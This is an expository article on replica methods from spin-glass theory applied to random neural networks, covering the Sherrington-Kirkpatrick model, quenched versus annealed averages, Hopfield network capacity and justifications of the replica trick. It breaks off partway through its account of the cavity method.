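# Replica methods from spin-glass theory applied to neural networks: averaging over random weights and the overlap between inputs

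## Random networks, spin glasses, and which variables are held fixed

The replica method, from statistical physics, calculates the typical behaviour of a large system with random parameters by averaging over several copies of the system at once. Physicists began using it in the 1970s to explain spin glasses, metal alloys whose magnetic atoms sit at random places and push one another in conflicting directions. An untrained neural network is also a large system with random parameters, its weights, and physicists have applied the method to several kinds of network since the 1980s.

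The central quantity in most of this work is the overlap between two configurations of the system, which is their inner product divided by their dimension. For two lists of plus and minus ones, an overlap of 1 means that they agree everywhere, and an overlap of 0 means that they agree on half the entries, as two random lists would. The configurations are inputs in one line of work, weight vectors in another and patterns of neural activity in a third, and a result about one need not hold for the others.

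### The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model

In a ferromagnet such as iron, each atom carries a small magnetic moment, its spin, and neighbouring spins lower their energy by pointing the same way. *Replica method for computational problems with randomness*, by Steinberg, Adomaityte and colleagues, describes what happens when iron atoms are mixed at random into copper. The interaction between two iron atoms then changes sign quickly with the distance between them, so some pairs favour alignment and others favour opposition. Often no arrangement satisfies every pair, which physicists call frustration. For example, if three spins each favour opposition to the other two, then once the first two point opposite ways, the third has to agree with one of them.

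Sherrington and Kirkpatrick (1975), in *Solvable model of a spin-glass*, dropped the geometry of the metal and let every spin interact with every other through a random Gaussian coupling. In the notation of Zecchina and Perrupato (2026), in *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions*, each of the $N$ spins $s_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and a configuration $s$ has the energy

$$E_J(s) = -\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j, \qquad J_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1/N).$$

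A positive coupling $J_{ij}$ lowers the energy when spins $i$ and $j$ agree, and a negative coupling lowers it when they differ. (In the original model, the couplings can also have a small positive mean, which allows an ordinary ferromagnetic phase.) A triangle of spins is frustrated when the product of its three couplings is negative. With random signs, each triangle has a probability of one half of being frustrated, so a large system almost never has a configuration that satisfies every pair.

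The variance $1/N$ sets the scale of the energy. For a configuration chosen independently of the couplings, $E_J$ is a sum of about $N^2/2$ independent terms of variance $1/N$, so its typical size is $\sqrt{N/2}$. But the lowest energy among all $2^N$ configurations is proportional to $N$. A random neural network has the same gap between a typical value of order $\sqrt{N}$ and an extreme value of order $N$.

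### Energy, temperature and frozen randomness

The function that assigns an energy to each configuration is the Hamiltonian, $H$. The Gibbs distribution turns energies into probabilities:

$$P(s) = \frac{e^{-\beta H(s)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_s e^{-\beta H(s)}.$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the distribution favours low energies. At $\beta = 0$ all configurations are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the probability concentrates on those with the lowest energy. The partition function $Z$ normalises the distribution, and most of the quantities physicists want can be computed from its logarithm. The mean energy is minus the derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $\beta$. The entropy is $\log Z$ plus $\beta$ times the mean energy, and is roughly the logarithm of the number of configurations with appreciable probability. The free energy is $-\log Z/\beta$, which equals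 the mean energy minus $1/\beta$ times the entropy. In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model it grows in proportion to $N$, so physicists usually study the free energy per spin, $f_J = -\log Z_J/(\beta N)$.

The subscript $J$ is a reminder that the couplings and the spins are random in different ways. Steinberg and colleagues explain that because atoms in the alloy move far more slowly than spins flip, it is reasonable to draw the couplings once and hold them fixed while the spins fluctuate. Physicists call variables held fixed in this way quenched, or frozen. Each draw of the couplings is a different sample of material with its own Gibbs distribution.

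A quantity is self-averaging if its fluctuations from one draw of the couplings to another vanish as $N$ grows (Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli, 2013, *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data*). The free energy per spin is self-averaging, so its value in almost any large sample is close to its average over all samples. But the exact arrangement of spins in a low-energy state depends on the particular couplings, so averaging over samples does not help to find it.

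The average of $\log Z$ can differ greatly from the logarithm of the average of $Z$. Suppose that $Z$ equals $e^{N}$ in nearly every sample but $e^{3N}$ in a fraction $e^{-N}$ of them. The average of $\log Z$, called the quenched average, is then very close to $N$, the value in a typical sample. The logarithm of the average of $Z$, called the annealed average, is close to $2N$ because the rare samples dominate the mean. The quenched average describes a typical system, but it is much harder to compute because the logarithm prevents us from averaging the terms of the sum $Z$ separately. The replica trick avoids averaging the logarithm directly by using the average of $Z^n$, the partition function of $n$ copies, or replicas, that share the same frozen couplings.

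### The random multilayer perceptron

A multilayer perceptron computes an output from an input vector by passing it through a chain of layers. Each unit, or neuron, in a layer forms a weighted sum of the values in the layer before and applies a fixed function to the result. Winer and Hanin (2025), in *Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians*, define the random version as follows. The input $x$ has $N^{(0)}$ components, there are $L$ hidden layers of widths $N^{(1)}, \dots, N^{(L)}$, and

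$$z^{(1)}_i = \sum_{j} W^{(1)}_{ij} x_j, \qquad z^{(\ell+1)}_i = \sum_{j} W^{(\ell+1)}_{ij}\, \sigma\big(z^{(\ell)}_j\big), \qquad H(x) = \sum_{i} W^{(L+1)}_i\, \sigma\big(z^{(L)}_i\big).$$

The weighted sums $z^{(\ell)}_i$ are called preactivations, and $\sigma(z^{(\ell)}_i)$ are the activations. The activation function $\sigma$ can be the hyperbolic tangent, the sine, or ReLU (which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero). The network has no bias terms. All weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero. The weights in layer $\ell$ have variance $1/N^{(\ell-1)}$, where $N^{(\ell-1)}$ is the number of terms in the sum, and those in the final linear readout have variance 1. The theory applies when all the widths go to infinity in fixed proportion to a single large number $N$.

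With this choice the preactivations stay of order 1 however wide the network is, while the output grows with the width. In the simplest case, the network has no hidden layer and $H(x) = \sum_i h_i x_i$, with standard Gaussian weights $h_i$. An input of squared length $N$ chosen before the weights are drawn gives a Gaussian output of typical size $\sqrt{N}$, while one chosen afterwards to point exactly against $h$ gives an output close to $-N$. Winer and Hanin find that in deeper networks too the extreme outputs are usually larger than the typical ones by a factor of the square root of the width. They write the output as $H$ because they treat it as an energy, and their readout convention makes its lowest values proportional to $N$, as in a spin glass. Dividing the output by $\sqrt{N}$ recovers the convention more common in machine learning, where typical outputs are of order 1.

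### Four problems under one name

Work on "spin glasses and neural networks" covers at least four problems. They differ in which variables are fixed and which are sampled or averaged over.

| Problem | Held fixed | Random | A replica is | An overlap compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed inputs | a few chosen inputs | the weights, with their original Gaussian distribution | one of the chosen inputs, passed through the same weights as the others | two inputs, or a layer's activations for them |
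| Sampled inputs | the weights | the input, from a Gibbs distribution with the network's output as energy | one input drawn for those weights | two sampled inputs, or a layer's activations for them |
| Sampled weights | the training data | the weights, from a Gibbs distribution with the training error as energy | one weight vector drawn for those data | two weight vectors |
| Sampled neuron states | the couplings between neurons | the on-off states of the neurons | one pattern of activity drawn for those couplings | two patterns of activity |

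Two inputs that pass through the same random weights become statistically linked when one averages over the weights, just as two copies of a spin glass do when one averages over their common couplings. The inputs can therefore be called replicas, although strictly speaking they are not, because they are fixed rather than sampled from a Gibbs distribution.

When the inputs are sampled instead, the weights are held fixed at one random draw. The Gibbs distribution, proportional to $e^{-\beta H(x)}$ times a standard Gaussian prior on $x$, puts more probability on inputs for which the output is large and negative. At $\beta = 0$ only the prior remains, and Winer and Hanin note that the overlaps in each layer then obey the same recursion as in the fixed-input problem. The two problems differ once $\beta$ is positive, because the sampled inputs then depend on the weights.

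When the data are held fixed, the theory describes learning. The model's parameters correspond to the spins, and the loss on the training set corresponds to the energy. *Neural networks* (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) places most of the statistical physics of learning here, with the data as the quenched disorder. The fixed-input problem is easily confused with learning because it also holds the inputs fixed and varies the weights, but its weights keep the distribution from which they were first drawn. In learning, the training error changes that distribution by making networks that fit the data more likely.

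The last row of the table is the closest to the original magnet. Advani and colleagues read the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model as a network in which $s_i$ is the activity of a neuron, $J_{ij}$ is the strength of a synapse, and $\beta$ reflects the level of noise. The weights are frozen, as they are when one samples inputs to a perceptron. However, the neurons in this network feed back on one another and all their states fluctuate, while in a perceptron only the input fluctuates, and it determines all the activations that follow. Advani and colleagues also give a biological reason for treating activity and learning as separate problems. Synapses hardly change over the milliseconds in which neurons fire. They change over seconds to minutes in response to experience, whose statistics can stay constant for even longer. Which variables count as frozen therefore depends on the timescale of interest.

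### Hopfield's memory and its capacity

Historically, replica calculations for neural networks sampled neuron states before they sampled weights. In 1974 Philip Anderson turned to the theory of spin glasses, and Sam Edwards saw that he could apply a replica calculation he had used for another kind of frozen disorder, according to *From the replica trick to the replica symmetry breaking technique* (2022). Their model appeared in 1975, as did that of Sherrington and Kirkpatrick, and *50 years of spin glass theory* (2025) credits the two papers together with opening new directions in several fields. Sherrington had chosen two-valued spins over Edwards's arrow-like ones because the algebra seemed simpler. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's model was not solved at low temperature until 1979, when Giorgio Parisi allowed different pairs of replicas to have different overlaps. Michel Talagrand proved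 Parisi's formulas some three decades after the model's introduction, according to *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists* (2022). Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, treated neurons as spins and memories as low-energy states. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, used replicas to calculate that such a network can hold about $0.14N$ patterns. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner instead held random data fixed and sampled the weights, to calculate how many patterns an optimal network could store. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, rederived her result without replicas.

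Hopfield's network has $N$ neurons, all connected to one another. To store $p$ patterns $\xi^1, \dots, \xi^p$, each a random list of $N$ plus and minus ones, one sets the couplings to

$$J_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mu=1}^{p} \xi^\mu_i \xi^\mu_j .$$

Recall starts from a damaged copy of a pattern. The neurons update one at a time in random order, each switching on or off according to the sign of its total input $\sum_j J_{ij}s_j$. No update can raise the energy, so the network settles in a local minimum, which may be the stored pattern. Pei (2025) notes in *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks* that with a single pattern the couplings do not conflict and the system is equivalent to a ferromagnet. Storing more patterns introduces frustration, meaning that the couplings conflict and cannot all be satisfied at once.

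Hopfield tested this on networks of 30 and 100 neurons. With 100 neurons, 5 patterns were almost always stable. With 15 patterns, about half drifted to nearby states with fewer than five errors, and the rest ended in very different states. Hopfield put the limit at about $0.15N$ patterns. Other researchers had shown that patterns remain exactly stable only if their number $p$ is below $N/(2\ln N)$. The two results seemed to conflict, because $N/(2\ln N)$ is a vanishing fraction of $N$.

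The replica calculation settled the matter. Write $\alpha = p/N$, and let $m$ be the overlap between the network's state and the pattern that it is recalling. (This overlap compares a state with a stored pattern. The overlap between two replicas is a separate quantity in the theory, $q$.) The input to each neuron consists of a signal of strength $m$, pointing the right way, and noise from all the other patterns. Amit and colleagues find that the noise is Gaussian with variance $\alpha r$. At zero temperature a neuron is wrong exactly when the noise outweighs the signal, which gives

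$$m = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2\alpha r}}\right), \qquad r = \frac{1}{(1-C)^2}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\alpha r}}\; e^{-m^2/(2\alpha r)} .$$

If the noise came only from the other patterns' chance resemblance to the one recalled, $r$ would be 1. It is larger because the noise makes some neurons wrong, and each wrong neuron can bring the state a little closer to another pattern, which adds to the noise on the rest. For small $\alpha$ this feedback converges, and the state stays very near the recalled pattern. Above $\alpha = 0.138$ the equations have no solution with nonzero $m$. Just below that value $m$ is 0.967 and $r$ is about 1.5, so retrieval fails abruptly when only about 1.5 per cent of the neurons are wrong.

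The error rate falls so fast as $\alpha$ shrinks that both earlier statements are correct. A network loaded in proportion to its size always makes a few errors, and they disappear completely only below $N/(2\ln N)$ patterns. The closeness of 0.138 to Hopfield's 0.15 is less significant than it may seem, because Hopfield's networks were small and their neurons took the values 0 and 1 with a threshold of zero, which by Hopfield's own estimate halves the storage at a given accuracy.

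Amit and colleagues find that retrieval states have the lowest energy only for $\alpha$ below about 0.05. Between 0.05 and 0.138, a spin-glass state that resembles none of the patterns has lower energy, but energy barriers proportional to $N$ surround the retrieval states, so a network that starts near one stays there. Their longer paper, *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation* (1987), reports simulations in which some overlap with the stored patterns survives even above the limit of 0.138, but with too many errors for the recall to be useful.

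The figure of 0.138 depends on the assumption that all pairs of replicas have the same overlap. This assumption fails at very low temperature, where it leads to a negative entropy, which is impossible for discrete spins. The failure is slight in the retrieval states, where the calculated entropy per neuron at the capacity limit is about $-0.0014$, compared with $-0.16$ in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model. A later calculation that relaxed the assumption gave a capacity of 0.144, but Steffan and Kühn (1994), in *Replica symmetry breaking in attractor neural network models*, could not reproduce that value and found only a slight increase over 0.138.

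## The replica trick and the average over Gaussian weights

The free energy per spin is self-averaging, so the quantity to compute is the quenched average, $\mathbb{E}\log Z$. Guerra and Toninelli proved that in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model $\log Z/N$ converges to a constant with probability 1, a theorem that *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists* presents in detail. According to *Replica Theory and Spin Glasses* (2014), the probability that $\log Z/(\beta N)$ differs from its average by $C$ or more is at most $e^{-NC^2/2}$, which is about four in a million for 10,000 spins and $C = 0.05$. Aronow and Lopatto (2026), in *Quantitative Parisi formulas and fluctuations in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, prove that at any fixed $\beta$ above 1 the variance of $\log Z$ grows no faster than $N^{7/15}$, while the mean of $\log Z$ grows like $N$.

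The annealed average, $\log \mathbb{E}Z$, can be badly wrong at low temperature. In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model the energy of any single configuration is a Gaussian variable of variance $(N-1)/2$, so $\mathbb{E}Z = 2^N e^{\beta^2(N-1)/4}$ and the annealed average per spin tends to $\log 2 + \beta^2/4$. Up to $\beta = 1$ this is also the typical value of $\log Z/N$. But it implies an entropy per spin of $\log 2 - \beta^2/4$, which is negative, and therefore impossible, once $\beta$ exceeds about 1.67. The annealed average in effect weights each draw of the couplings by its own $Z$, so rare draws with unusually low energies dominate it as $\beta$ grows. The lecture notes *The quenched free energy and replicas* describe the result as the behaviour of a system whose couplings are atypical and change with the temperature.

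### The replica identity

The replica trick replaces the average of a logarithm with averages of powers. For small $n$, $Z^n = e^{n\log Z}$ is close to $1 + n\log Z$, so $\log \mathbb{E}Z^n$ is close to $n\,\mathbb{E}\log Z$. Dividing by $n$ and letting $n$ go to 0 gives

$$\mathbb{E}\log Z = \lim_{n\to 0}\frac{1}{n}\log \mathbb{E}Z^n .$$

The next term of the expansion shows how the right-hand side approaches its limit:

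$$\frac{1}{n}\log\mathbb{E}Z^n = \mathbb{E}\log Z + \frac{n}{2}\operatorname{Var}(\log Z) + \dots$$

The number $n$ sets how much extra weight the average gives to samples with a large $Z$. Setting $n = 1$ gives the annealed average. As $n$ goes to 0, all samples count equally, which gives the quenched average. The left-hand expression never decreases as $n$ grows, so the annealed average is at least as large as the quenched one.

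The identity is exact at any finite size, provided that small powers of $Z$ have finite averages. It helps because, when $n$ is a positive integer, the couplings appear in $Z^n$ only in the exponent, so one can average over them. One first takes $n$ to be an integer, averages over the couplings, rewrites the result in terms of overlaps and evaluates it for large $N$. One then treats $n$ as a real number and lets it go to 0. *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) traces physicists' use of the trick to Marc Kac in 1968.

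### Averaging over the couplings

In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, let $s^1, \dots, s^n$ be the configurations of the $n$ replicas. Then

$$Z^n = \sum_{s^1,\dots,s^n} \exp\Big(\beta\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\sum_{a=1}^n s^a_i s^a_j\Big).$$

A Gaussian variable $J$ with mean zero and variance $1/N$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}e^{tJ} = e^{t^2/(2N)}$. Since the couplings are independent, one can apply this to each of them separately, with $t = \beta\sum_a s^a_i s^a_j$. Squaring $t$ produces a double sum over replicas, and the average of the exponential becomes

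$$\exp\Big(\frac{\beta^2}{2N}\sum_{a,b}\sum_{i<j} s^a_i s^b_i\, s^a_j s^b_j\Big) = \exp\Big(\frac{N\beta^2}{4}\sum_{a,b} Q_{ab}^2 - \frac{n^2\beta^2}{4}\Big), \qquad Q_{ab} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i s^a_i s^b_i .$$

The equality holds because the sum over pairs of sites is $\frac{1}{2}\left[(NQ_{ab})^2 - N\right]$. The last term in the exponent does not grow with $N$, and physicists usually drop it. Some mathematicians remove it by changing the model. *Upper deviations of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick free energy* (Pei, 2026) uses a Hamiltonian that also has diagonal terms $i = j$, which add an independent Gaussian variable of variance $\beta^2/2$ to $\log Z$.

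The replicas have the same couplings but do not interact before the average. Averaging removes the couplings and introduces an interaction between replicas that depends on their overlaps. Each pair of distinct replicas contributes a factor $e^{N\beta^2 Q_{ab}^2/2}$, since it appears twice in the double sum. With $N = 100$ and $\beta = 1$, an overlap of 0.3 multiplies the weight of the pair by about 90. The interaction arises because replicas with the same couplings have the same low-energy configurations, so the likely configurations of one give information about the other.

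Large overlaps are rarer among pairs of configurations, which counteracts this attraction. The fraction of pairs of random configurations with an overlap near $Q$ is about $e^{-NQ^2/2}$ when $Q$ is small, and it falls off even faster when $Q$ is large. For a single pair, the attraction is therefore strong enough to produce an overlap only when $\beta$ is above 1, the value at which the model has its phase transition.

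The calculation used only the fact that the energies are Gaussian with a covariance that depends on the overlap. Suppose that $H$ has mean zero and

$$\mathbb{E}\,H(x)H(x') = N f\!\left(\frac{x\cdot x'}{N}\right).$$

The sum $\sum_a H(x^a)$ is then a Gaussian variable of variance $N\sum_{ab} f(Q_{ab})$, and

$$\mathbb{E}\exp\Big(-\beta\sum_a H(x^a)\Big) = \exp\Big(\frac{N\beta^2}{2}\sum_{a,b} f(Q_{ab})\Big).$$

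The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model has $f(q) = q^2/2$, apart from the small correction above. A linear network $H(x) = h\cdot x$ with standard Gaussian weights has $f(q) = q$.

### The dual matrix and the saddle point

It remains to sum or integrate over the configurations. Their weight now depends on them only through the $n \times n$ matrix $Q$, so one can make $Q$ itself a variable of integration. To force each $Q_{ab}$ to equal the actual overlap, one introduces a second matrix $\Sigma$, the dual matrix, and inserts the factor

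$$\exp\Big(-\frac12\sum_{a,b}\Sigma_{ab}\,(N Q_{ab} - x^a\cdot x^b)\Big).$$

Integrating $\Sigma_{ab}$ along the imaginary axis gives zero unless $NQ_{ab} = x^a\cdot x^b$. The benefit is that $x^a\cdot x^b$ is a sum over components, so the exponential splits into $N$ identical factors, one for each component. Leaving out constants that do not matter at large $N$,

$$\mathbb{E}Z^n = \int dQ\, d\Sigma\; e^{N S(Q,\Sigma)}, \qquad S = \frac{\beta^2}{2}\sum_{a,b} f(Q_{ab}) - \frac12\sum_{a,b}\Sigma_{ab}Q_{ab} + \log w(\Sigma).$$

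Here $w(\Sigma)$ is the sum or integral of $e^{\frac12\sum_{ab}\Sigma_{ab}u_a u_b}$ over $u_1,\dots,u_n$, the values of one component in the $n$ replicas. For spins, each $u_a$ is $\pm1$. For inputs with a Gaussian prior, each $u_a$ is a real number and the prior multiplies the exponential.

The exponent is proportional to $N$ while the number of integration variables stays fixed, so for large $N$ the integral depends on the stationary point of $S$. Setting the derivatives with respect to $Q_{ab}$ and $\Sigma_{ab}$ to zero gives

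$$\Sigma_{ab} = \beta^2 f'(Q_{ab}), \qquad Q_{ab} = \langle u_a u_b\rangle_\Sigma ,$$

where the angle brackets are an average with the weight that appears in $w(\Sigma)$. A problem with $N$ variables and random couplings has become a problem with $n$ variables and no randomness. The matrix $Q$ determines how strongly these $n$ variables interact, and their correlations must in turn reproduce $Q$. Networks with hidden layers need a pair of matrices $Q$ and $\Sigma$ for each layer.

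### A network with no hidden layer

Winer and Hanin illustrate the method with the linear network $H(x) = h\cdot x$ and a standard Gaussian prior on the input. Here one can compute everything without replicas and compare. Completing the square in the integral over $x$ gives

$$Z = \int \frac{d^N x}{(2\pi)^{N/2}}\; e^{-\beta h\cdot x - |x|^2/2} = e^{\beta^2|h|^2/2}.$$

Since $|h|^2$ has mean $N$, the quenched average is $\mathbb{E}\log Z = N\beta^2/2$. The average of $Z^n$ is a product of $N$ one-dimensional Gaussian integrals:

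$$\mathbb{E}Z^n = \mathbb{E}\,e^{n\beta^2|h|^2/2} = (1 - n\beta^2)^{-N/2} \qquad \text{for } n\beta^2 < 1 .$$

Setting $n = 1$ gives the annealed average, $\log\mathbb{E}Z = -\tfrac{N}{2}\log(1-\beta^2)$.

The replica calculation averages over $h$ first. With $f(q) = q$, the general formula gives the factor $\exp(\tfrac{N\beta^2}{2}\sum_{ab}Q_{ab})$. The remaining integral over each component is Gaussian, with $w(\Sigma) = \det(I-\Sigma)^{-1/2}$, so

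$$S = \frac{\beta^2}{2}\sum_{a,b}Q_{ab} - \frac12\sum_{a,b}\Sigma_{ab}Q_{ab} - \frac12\log\det(I-\Sigma).$$

The stationarity conditions are $\Sigma_{ab} = \beta^2$ for every pair, including $a = b$, and $Q = (I-\Sigma)^{-1}$. The matrix $I - \Sigma$ has the eigenvalue $1 - n\beta^2$ for the vector $(1,\dots,1)$ and the eigenvalue 1 for the $n-1$ directions perpendicular to it. Its inverse is

$$Q_{ab} = \delta_{ab} + \frac{\beta^2}{1-n\beta^2},$$

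where $\delta_{ab}$ is 1 if $a = b$ and 0 otherwise. At this point the first two terms of $S$ cancel, and the determinant gives $\mathbb{E}Z^n = (1-n\beta^2)^{-N/2}$, the same as the direct calculation. (In the intermediate steps of their April 2025 preprint, Winer and Hanin write the coupling term $\beta^2\sum_{ab} Q_{ab}$ with a minus sign. It should be a plus, because the average of $e^X$ for a Gaussian $X$ of mean zero cannot be less than 1. Their final formulas are correct.)

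For $N = 100$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the values are as follows.

| $n$ | $\frac1n \log\mathbb{E}Z^n$ |
|---|---|
| limit $n \to 0$ (quenched) | 12.50 |
| 0.01 | 12.52 |
| 0.1 | 12.66 |
| 1 (annealed) | 14.38 |
| 2 | 17.33 |
| 3 | 23.10 |
| 4 or more | infinite |

The gap between 12.5 and 14.4 grows in proportion to $N$, because both averages do. The two averages also predict different mean outputs. The quenched average gives $-N\beta = -50$, while the annealed average gives $-N\beta/(1-\beta^2) \approx -67$. The annealed calculation weights each draw by $Z = e^{\beta^2|h|^2/2}$, which is larger for longer weight vectors, so in effect it gives each weight a variance of $1/(1-\beta^2) = 4/3$ instead of 1. As $\beta$ approaches 1, this variance and the annealed average both diverge, although $\mathbb{E}\log Z$ only approaches $N/2$.

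One can also check the overlaps directly. For fixed $h$, the Gibbs distribution of $x$ is a Gaussian centred at $-\beta h$ with variance 1 in each direction. Two independently sampled inputs share only this centre, so their overlap is close to $\beta^2|h|^2/N$, or $\beta^2$ for a typical $h$. The replica formula gives the same value at $n = 0$. At other values of $n$, the formula has an extra factor $1/(1-n\beta^2)$, which is the variance of each component of $h$ when draws of $h$ are weighted by $Z^n$.

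### Do the integers determine the answer?

In this example, the formula for integer $n$ was also valid near $n = 0$. In general, a function's values at the positive integers do not determine its values elsewhere. Adding a multiple of $\sin(\pi n)$ changes no integer value but changes the slope at $n = 0$, and the replica method uses the slope of $\log\mathbb{E}Z^n$ at that point.

Tanaka (2007), in *Moment Problem in Replica Method*, treats this as a question about probability distributions, namely whether the averages of $Z, Z^2, Z^3, \dots$ determine the average of $\log Z$. Tanaka constructs random variables for which they do not. In a simple case, $y = \log Z$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 100. Multiplying the probability density of $y$ by $1 + \sin(2\pi y/100)$ gives another distribution with exactly the same integer moments of $Z$. But the mean of $\log Z$ rises from 0 to about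 5.2, roughly half the original standard deviation.

Carlson's theorem gives a condition that rules this out. If two functions are analytic for complex $n$ with positive real part, agree at all the non-negative integers and grow more slowly than $e^{\pi|n|}$, they are identical. The function $\sin(\pi n)$ grows at this limiting rate along the imaginary axis. Ogure and Kabashima (2008), in *On analyticity with respect to the replica number in random energy models*, point out that the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model fails the condition, because $(\mathbb{E}Z^n)^{1/N}$ grows like $e^{Cn^2}$ for some constant $C$. This growth can be seen in the Gaussian average above, where the exponent is $N\beta^2n^2/4$ when all $n$ replicas have the same configuration, since each of the $n^2$ overlaps is then 1. The linear network is even further from meeting the condition, since it has only three finite integer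 moments at $\beta = 0.5$ and none at $\beta = 1$. *One more discussion of the replica trick* (2010) describes another solvable model whose moments diverge beyond a certain $n$.

Carlson's condition is sufficient but not necessary for a unique continuation, so the result can still be correct when the condition fails, as it is for the linear network.

### The order of the limits

The order of the limits is also a problem, because the identity requires taking $n \to 0$ at finite $N$ before letting $N$ grow, while the saddle-point calculation takes $N \to \infty$ first, with $n$ fixed. Van Hemmen and Palmer, in *The replica method and solvable spin glass model*, proved that the two limits can be exchanged for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model. They attributed the unphysical result of the model's original replica solution to the non-unique continuation from integer $n$. Van Hemmen and Palmer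 (1982), in *The thermodynamic limit and the replica method for short-range random systems*, also justified the exchange for spins with short-range random interactions.

However, their theorem for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model concerns real values of $n$ close to 0, while the calculation starts from integers. Even if the continuation is unique at every finite $N$, the behaviour can change sharply at some $n$ between 0 and 1 in the limit $N\to\infty$. A formula that is correct at all the integers then fails below that point.

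Ogure and Kabashima show this in a discrete random energy model. It has $2^N$ configurations with independent energies, each distributed as the number of heads in $M$ coin tosses minus $M/2$. Because the energies are bounded, the model meets Carlson's condition after a harmless rescaling of $Z$, so at finite $N$ there is only one possible continuation. Take $M = 2N$ and $\beta = 4$, which is a low temperature for this model. For large $N$ and every positive integer $n$, their formulas give

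$$\frac1N\log\mathbb{E}Z^n = \log 2 + 2\log\cosh(2n),$$

which is the contribution of all $n$ replicas sitting in the same configuration. This cannot hold down to $n = 0$, where it gives $\log 2$ although $Z^0 = 1$. The other simple possibility, in which all the replicas sit in different configurations, gives $3.34\,n$. It agrees with the first formula at $n = 1$ and correctly vanishes at $n = 0$, but its slope is the annealed average.

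The true function follows the first formula down to $n \approx 0.52$ and is the straight line $3.12\,n$ below that. The slope 3.12 is $\beta$ times $0.78$, and $-0.78N$ is the lowest energy that occurs in a typical sample. So at this temperature the system has frozen into its lowest energy levels, and neither formula describes this freezing. A replica calculation with broken replica symmetry produces the straight line. Ogure and Kabashima conclude that in random energy models the need for replica symmetry breaking comes from the change of behaviour at large $N$, not from an ambiguous continuation. Van Hemmen and Palmer's explanation could still hold for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, where the continuation might be ambiguous.

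### Evidence for the method

Mathematicians can now avoid the integers altogether in several spin-glass models. Chen, Guionnet and colleagues (2026), in *One-sided large deviations for the ground-state energy of spin glasses*, prove a formula for the large-$N$ limit of $\frac{1}{nN}\log\mathbb{E}Z^n$ at every real $n$ between 0 and 1, extending earlier results of Talagrand and of Contucci and Mingione. They too use copies of the system, but infinitely many of them, each with its own independent couplings. They give the copies random weights $v_k$ from a Poisson-Dirichlet process, a standard random way of dividing 1 into infinitely many parts, which has the property that

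$$\mathbb{E}\log\sum_k v_k Z_k = \frac1n\log\mathbb{E}Z^n .$$

The process has a parameter $n$, which can be any number between 0 and 1. Setting $n = 0$ in the final formula gives Parisi's formula for the free energy.

The same approach gives explicit error bounds for the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model. Aronow and Lopatto add the same Gaussian variable to all the energies, as in Pei's version of the model, and show that $\frac{1}{nN}\log\mathbb{E}Z^n$ differs from its limit by at most a constant times $\beta/\sqrt N$ for every $n$ between 0 and 1/2. Because the same bound holds for all these values of $n$, the two limits give the same result in either order.

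In 1983 Kondor used replicas to calculate that, just below the critical temperature, the limit of $\frac{1}{nN}\log\mathbb{E}Z^n$ exceeds its value at $n = 0$ by an amount proportional to $n^5$. Parisi and Rizzo later extended the prediction to all lower temperatures. Aronow and Lopatto proved that the fifth power is right, and Pei proved that the predicted coefficient is right for every $\beta > 1$. In the linear network, the excess starts at order $n$ because the variance of $\log Z$ is proportional to $N$. The spin glass has no linear term because its variance of $\log Z$ grows much more slowly than $N$.

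Exact solutions of simpler models also support the method. Shinzato (2016), in *Validation of the Replica Trick for Simple Models*, tested the continuation from integers on several of them and judged it robust. *One more discussion of the replica trick* concludes from decades of comparisons that the method is right "with a few exceptions". The models in these comparisons can be solved by other means, so they may well be easier than the ones for which researchers need replicas. *Replica approach to mean-variance portfolio optimization* (2016), which calls the continuation the weak link of the method, conjectures that it is safe when the function to be minimised is convex, since there is then only one solution to find. The linear network is such a case, because $\beta h\cdot x + |x|^2/2$ has a single minimum. A nonlinear network's output is not convex in general, so the conjecture does not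 cover nonlinear networks in general.

Parisi's formula has been proved, but as *The free energy limit of the SYK model at high temperature* (2026) notes, neither half of the proof relied on the replica method. The proof confirms the result of the replica calculation without justifying its steps. Most neural networks have no such proof, so researchers compare the prediction with simulations. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025), a typical example, assumes that the limits commute and that certain quantities in the network are jointly Gaussian. It supports the second assumption by the close match between the theory and measured generalisation curves. Such a match tests all the assumptions together, and only at the sizes and settings simulated.

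### The cavity method

In the 1980s, Mézard, Parisi and Virasoro developed another way to solve these models, the cavity method. It compares a system of $N$ spins with the same system after one more spin is added, and requires that the new spin behave like the others. It involves no powers of $Z$ and no continuation.

Suppose we add a new spin $s_0$ to the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, with random couplings $J_{0i}$ to the $N$ old spins. The field on $s_0$ is $g = \sum_i J_{0i}s_i$. We compute the distribution of $g$ in the system without $s_0$, because there the old spins do not yet depend on the new couplings. Let $m_i$ be the mean of $s_i$ under the Gibbs distribution of the old system. Then $q = \frac1N\sum_i m_i^2$ is the expected overlap between two configurations sampled independently from this distribution with the same couplings.

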